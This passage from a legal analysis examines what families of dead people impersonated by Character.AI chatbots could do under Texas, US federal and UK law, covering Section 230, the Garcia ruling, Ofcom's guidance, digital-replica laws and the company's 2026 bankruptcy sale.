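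The company told eSafety that it tested its safety tools for precision (the share of flagged items that break the rules) and recall (the share of rule-breaking items that the tools flag). A recall figure for impersonation would show how much the tools missed. eSafety had asked only about child abuse, self-harm and pornography, so the company may never have measured recall for impersonation.

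## What could families and regulators do beyond asking for removal?

Nothing suggests that the Crecentes, the Russells or Esther Ghey used Character.AI, so they were not parties to its Terms of Service. They could not easily sue the company for failing to enforce its own rules, because outsiders can rarely enforce a contract. This also helped them, because the company could not readily force them into private arbitration, as it tried to do with A.F. But they would have to base any claim on general law, which gives the dead little protection.

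### Does Texas protect the name of someone who was not famous?

Drew Crecente's most obvious claim is the right of publicity, which in Texas survives death. The Texas Property Code's *Use of a Deceased Individual's Name, Voice, Signature, Photograph, or Likeness* (1987) creates a property right that lasts 50 years after death, so Jennifer's would run until 2056. If she had no spouse or children and had not transferred the right, it belongs to her surviving parents. Only people who together own more than half of it can exercise it, so two parents with equal shares would both have to agree.

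The main obstacle is that the statute covers only people whose name or likeness had "commercial value" when they died or gained it later. The person doesn't have to be famous, but a student's name has no obvious market price. Crecente could cite the nonprofit he runs in Jennifer's name as evidence of commercial value. He could also argue that the company used her name to attract users, but that argument is close to circular, because the requirement would exclude nobody if any use by a business proved commercial value. The Character also had only 69 chats, so it can have earned the company very little.

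If he got past that test, the rest of the statute would help him more than some summaries suggest. The Digital Media Law Project's *Texas Right of Publicity Law* and Right of Publicity Roadmap's *Texas* both describe a ban on using a dead person's identity in merchandise or advertising. The statute bars use without written consent "in any manner, including" those two, and Texas courts normally read "including" as introducing examples. The statute exempts plays, books, films, broadcasts, news, political material and single works of fine art. Chatbots aren't on that list, though the company could argue that interactive fiction deserves the same treatment as a book.

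A successful claimant recovers actual damages or $2,500, whichever is greater, plus legal fees and any profits from the use. The court can add punitive damages, but a case about one little-used Character would probably not be worth much.

Texas judge-made law also lets people sue over the misuse of their identity. They may recover for mental anguish as well as financial loss, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Misappropriation and Right of Publicity*. However, Texas courts have treated such privacy claims as belonging only to the living, so Crecente could not bring one on Jennifer's behalf.

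### Could her father sue over his own distress?

Crecente is alive, so he can sue over harm to himself. But in *Boyles v. Kerr* (1993), the Texas Supreme Court rejected any general duty to avoid carelessly causing distress. He would have to prove that someone acted intentionally or recklessly, that the conduct was extreme and outrageous, and that it caused him severe distress.

Nobody has shown that the creator meant any harm. The company would be hard to call reckless, since it had no reason to know Jennifer's name, and particularly since it deleted the Character soon after her family complained. The case for recklessness would be stronger if a second Character of Jennifer appeared, because the company has known her name since October 2024 and her father had asked it to block new ones.

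### Section 230 and the two kinds of content in a Character

A claim against the company also has to get past Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Davidson and Brito (2026) write in *Product Liability and Safety 2026* that courts used to read this protection broadly, but that many recent rulings have narrowed it for claims about a platform's design. Their firm represents plaintiffs, so they have an interest in that trend.

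Section 230 doesn't apply equally to every part of a character. The user supplies the name, photograph and greeting, and the law will usually defeat a claim that a site should have taken these down. The company's own model writes the replies, so it is much harder for the company to call those somebody else's information. Crecente complained about the profile, which is harder to challenge under this law than the replies. The company's defence would be weaker if its own software had written the biography, but nobody has established that it did.

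Section 230 doesn't apply to intellectual property claims, which might help families who sue under the right of publicity. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether this exception covers that right, which comes from state law. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, held in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021) that it can. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, had limited the exception to federal intellectual property in *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007). So Crecente's claim could fail on this point in California, the company's home state, but might survive it in Pennsylvania.

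Section 230 would not shield the person who made the Character from responsibility for their own words. But Crecente would first have to identify that person, probably from the records he had asked the company to keep.

### What *Garcia v. Character Technologies* decided

The best-known lawsuit against the company, which Megan Garcia brought over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III, did not concern impersonation. In May 2025, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on the defendants' request to dismiss the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true and ask only whether they would support a legal claim. Goldman points out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the court therefore could not consider evidence of what Google, another defendant, had done to correct problems with the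 technology.

The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred the whole case because users have a right to receive what Characters write. The judge let them argue on the users' behalf but found that they had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". She was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that they were. This left the question open, though people sometimes describe it as a ruling that chatbot output is not speech. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page from a free-speech group, calls the judge's analysis "cursory" and notes that defendants have no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately.

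The judge also accepted that the app was a product under Florida's product-liability law, but only for claims about defects in its design, such as a failure to check users' ages, and not for claims about the "ideas or expressions within the app". A family's objection to a Character's name and photograph would concern content, but the family could instead argue that the site's design is defective because it lets anyone publish a Character of a named person without checking for consent. Even then, product-liability law mostly compensates physical injury and property damage rather than grief.

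The judge dismissed only one of Garcia's claims, intentional infliction of emotional distress, for failing to meet the legal requirements. Florida law generally requires conduct aimed at the plaintiff, or at a close relative in the plaintiff's presence, and Garcia had not known about her son's chats. The judge also found that the alleged conduct was not outrageous enough, partly because it involved no physical contact. A parent who finds a Character of a dead child could argue that it is aimed at the surviving family, but that would be hard to prove against a stranger who may never have thought about them. A Texas court would not have to follow the Florida ruling, but the company would cite it.

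The order does not discuss Section 230. According to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), the case settled in January 2026 and was one of several about harm to teenagers that the company settled that year. No jury heard the evidence and no appeal court reviewed the judge's reasoning, so *Garcia* gives families like the Crecentes very little to rely on.

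### The dead in British law

The families of Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey had even fewer claims. The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 defines personal data as information about an identifiable "living individual", so neither girl's name nor photograph counted as her personal data. Under English law, nobody can sue for defamation of the dead, and relatives can sue only if the words also damage their own reputations. Likewise, only the person whose privacy is at stake can sue over misuse of private information, although a relative may have a claim if a Character reveals something private about that relative.

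British law gave Esther Ghey ways to challenge the chatbot users had made of her, but not the one of her daughter. Her own name and image are personal data, so she could ask the company to erase them and complain to the Information Commissioner if it refused. She could also sue for defamation if the chatbot of her had made false statements that seriously harmed her reputation.

### Ofcom's letter of November 2024

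Ofcom published its open letter about a week after it learned of the British Characters. In the letter, it explained how the Online Safety Act, a 2023 law that makes online services responsible for managing certain risks, applies to chatbots. The Act covers any site where users can create chatbots and make them available to other users. Ofcom specifically included tools for making chatbots that "mimic the personas of real and fictional people". Under this reading, the Act applies whether or not the person portrayed is alive.

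The Act is concerned with content that other users can encounter, so these rules probably cover an Unlisted Character, which anyone with the link can open, but probably not a Private one.

Ofcom also treats whatever these chatbots write as "user-generated content", which brings it within the company's legal duties in Britain. In the United States, the company would want a court to classify a Character's replies as the user's content, because Section 230 might then protect the company.

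Those duties include assessing the risk that users will meet harmful content, taking proportionate steps to reduce it, and making it easy to report material that is illegal or harmful to children. Ofcom's draft codes added a named person responsible for compliance and a trained, adequately staffed moderation team able to remove illegal posts quickly. None of this was in force when the Telegraph found the Characters. Services had until mid-March 2025 to assess the risk of illegal content, and the duties to protect children took effect that July. Ofcom can now fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but it doesn't rule on individual complaints.

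The letter doesn't say that a distressing Character of a dead child is illegal. Under the Act, content is illegal only if it amounts to a criminal offence. A name, a photograph and a friendly greeting normally don't, though they might if the creator was harassing the family. The Act also made it an offence to send a message that the sender knows is false and intends to cause its likely audience serious enough psychological harm, but a prosecutor would have to prove that intention. A Character that encouraged suicide could break the law whoever it portrayed. Unless a Character amounts to an offence, the company could leave it up and still comply with its duties on illegal content.

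Another duty in the Act would fit the families' complaint better. It requires the largest services to apply their own terms consistently, so Ofcom could enforce a service's own ban on impersonation. But regulations made in 2025 limit this duty to services with more than seven million UK users, and in some cases the threshold is far higher. Character.AI had roughly 20 million monthly users worldwide, so it was very probably too small.

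The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also helps some bereaved parents. When a coroner investigates a child's death, Ofcom can require online services to preserve data about that child's own activity. Crecente instead wanted to preserve data about a stranger who had used his daughter's name.

### Would a digital-replica law help?

Several American lawmakers have responded to AI imitations with laws on "digital replicas", which usually means realistic computer-generated copies of a person's voice or appearance. A 2024 California law extended the state's protection for the dead to such replicas. However, that protection covers only people whose identity had commercial value at death or because of it, and the new rule applies to recordings and audiovisual works. The NO FAKES Act, a federal bill that senators reintroduced in 2025, also centres on realistic voices and images.

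Jennifer's Character used a real photograph and typed text, so it was probably not a digital replica. Lawyers for Setzer's mother described an imitation of his voice, which is much closer to what these measures target.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, also from 2024, suits private people best. It protects everyone's name, photograph, voice and likeness, even after death and even if the person never made money from them. But the protection lasts only ten years after death unless the heirs keep using the identity commercially. If Jennifer had lived in Tennessee, her family's protection would probably have ended in 2016. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 requires sites to remove material on request, but it covers only intimate images.

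### What happens to the Characters when the company is sold?

Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025. Neither this ban nor its earlier limits for minors helped the people portrayed. The Kentucky Attorney General, who sued the company in January 2026, alleges that children could bypass the ban with a false birthdate. The complaint treats celebrity personas as something that attracts children, not as a wrong to the celebrities.

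The company filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Two days later, a coalition of state attorneys general gave the court its conditions for any buyer. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), these included better age checks, safeguards for users in crisis, and the removal of Characters that claim to be therapists, doctors or lawyers. None of them covered Characters based on private or dead people. One condition, that all users have a chance to delete their data before a sale, might have made it harder for a family to trace a Character's creator.

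In *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, Rijo (2026) found that the template contract for buyers of the platform included none of the states' nine conditions. The template was a blank form, and the court could still impose conditions when it approves a sale. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia later opposed the sale of user data over the privacy of people who had used the site.

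On December 2, the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the platform, with a bid of over $32 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says that existing users will keep their Characters, so any undiscovered Characters of real people will presumably pass to the new owner. Under-18s' accounts and associated data will not transfer. The court is due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8, and the company expects to complete it around December 31.

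The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) asks for a sale "free and clear" of existing claims, as far as bankruptcy law allows. A family with a claim from 2024 would then probably have to seek payment from what remains of the old company, alongside its other creditors. The new owner would still be responsible for its own conduct after the sale, such as ignoring a complaint about a Character.

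The buyer has committed to maintaining the site's "high safety and privacy standards", but the announcement doesn't mention impersonation or who will handle removal requests. It also doesn't specify whether the sale includes the blocklists. Without them, users could again create Characters under names the company had blocked.
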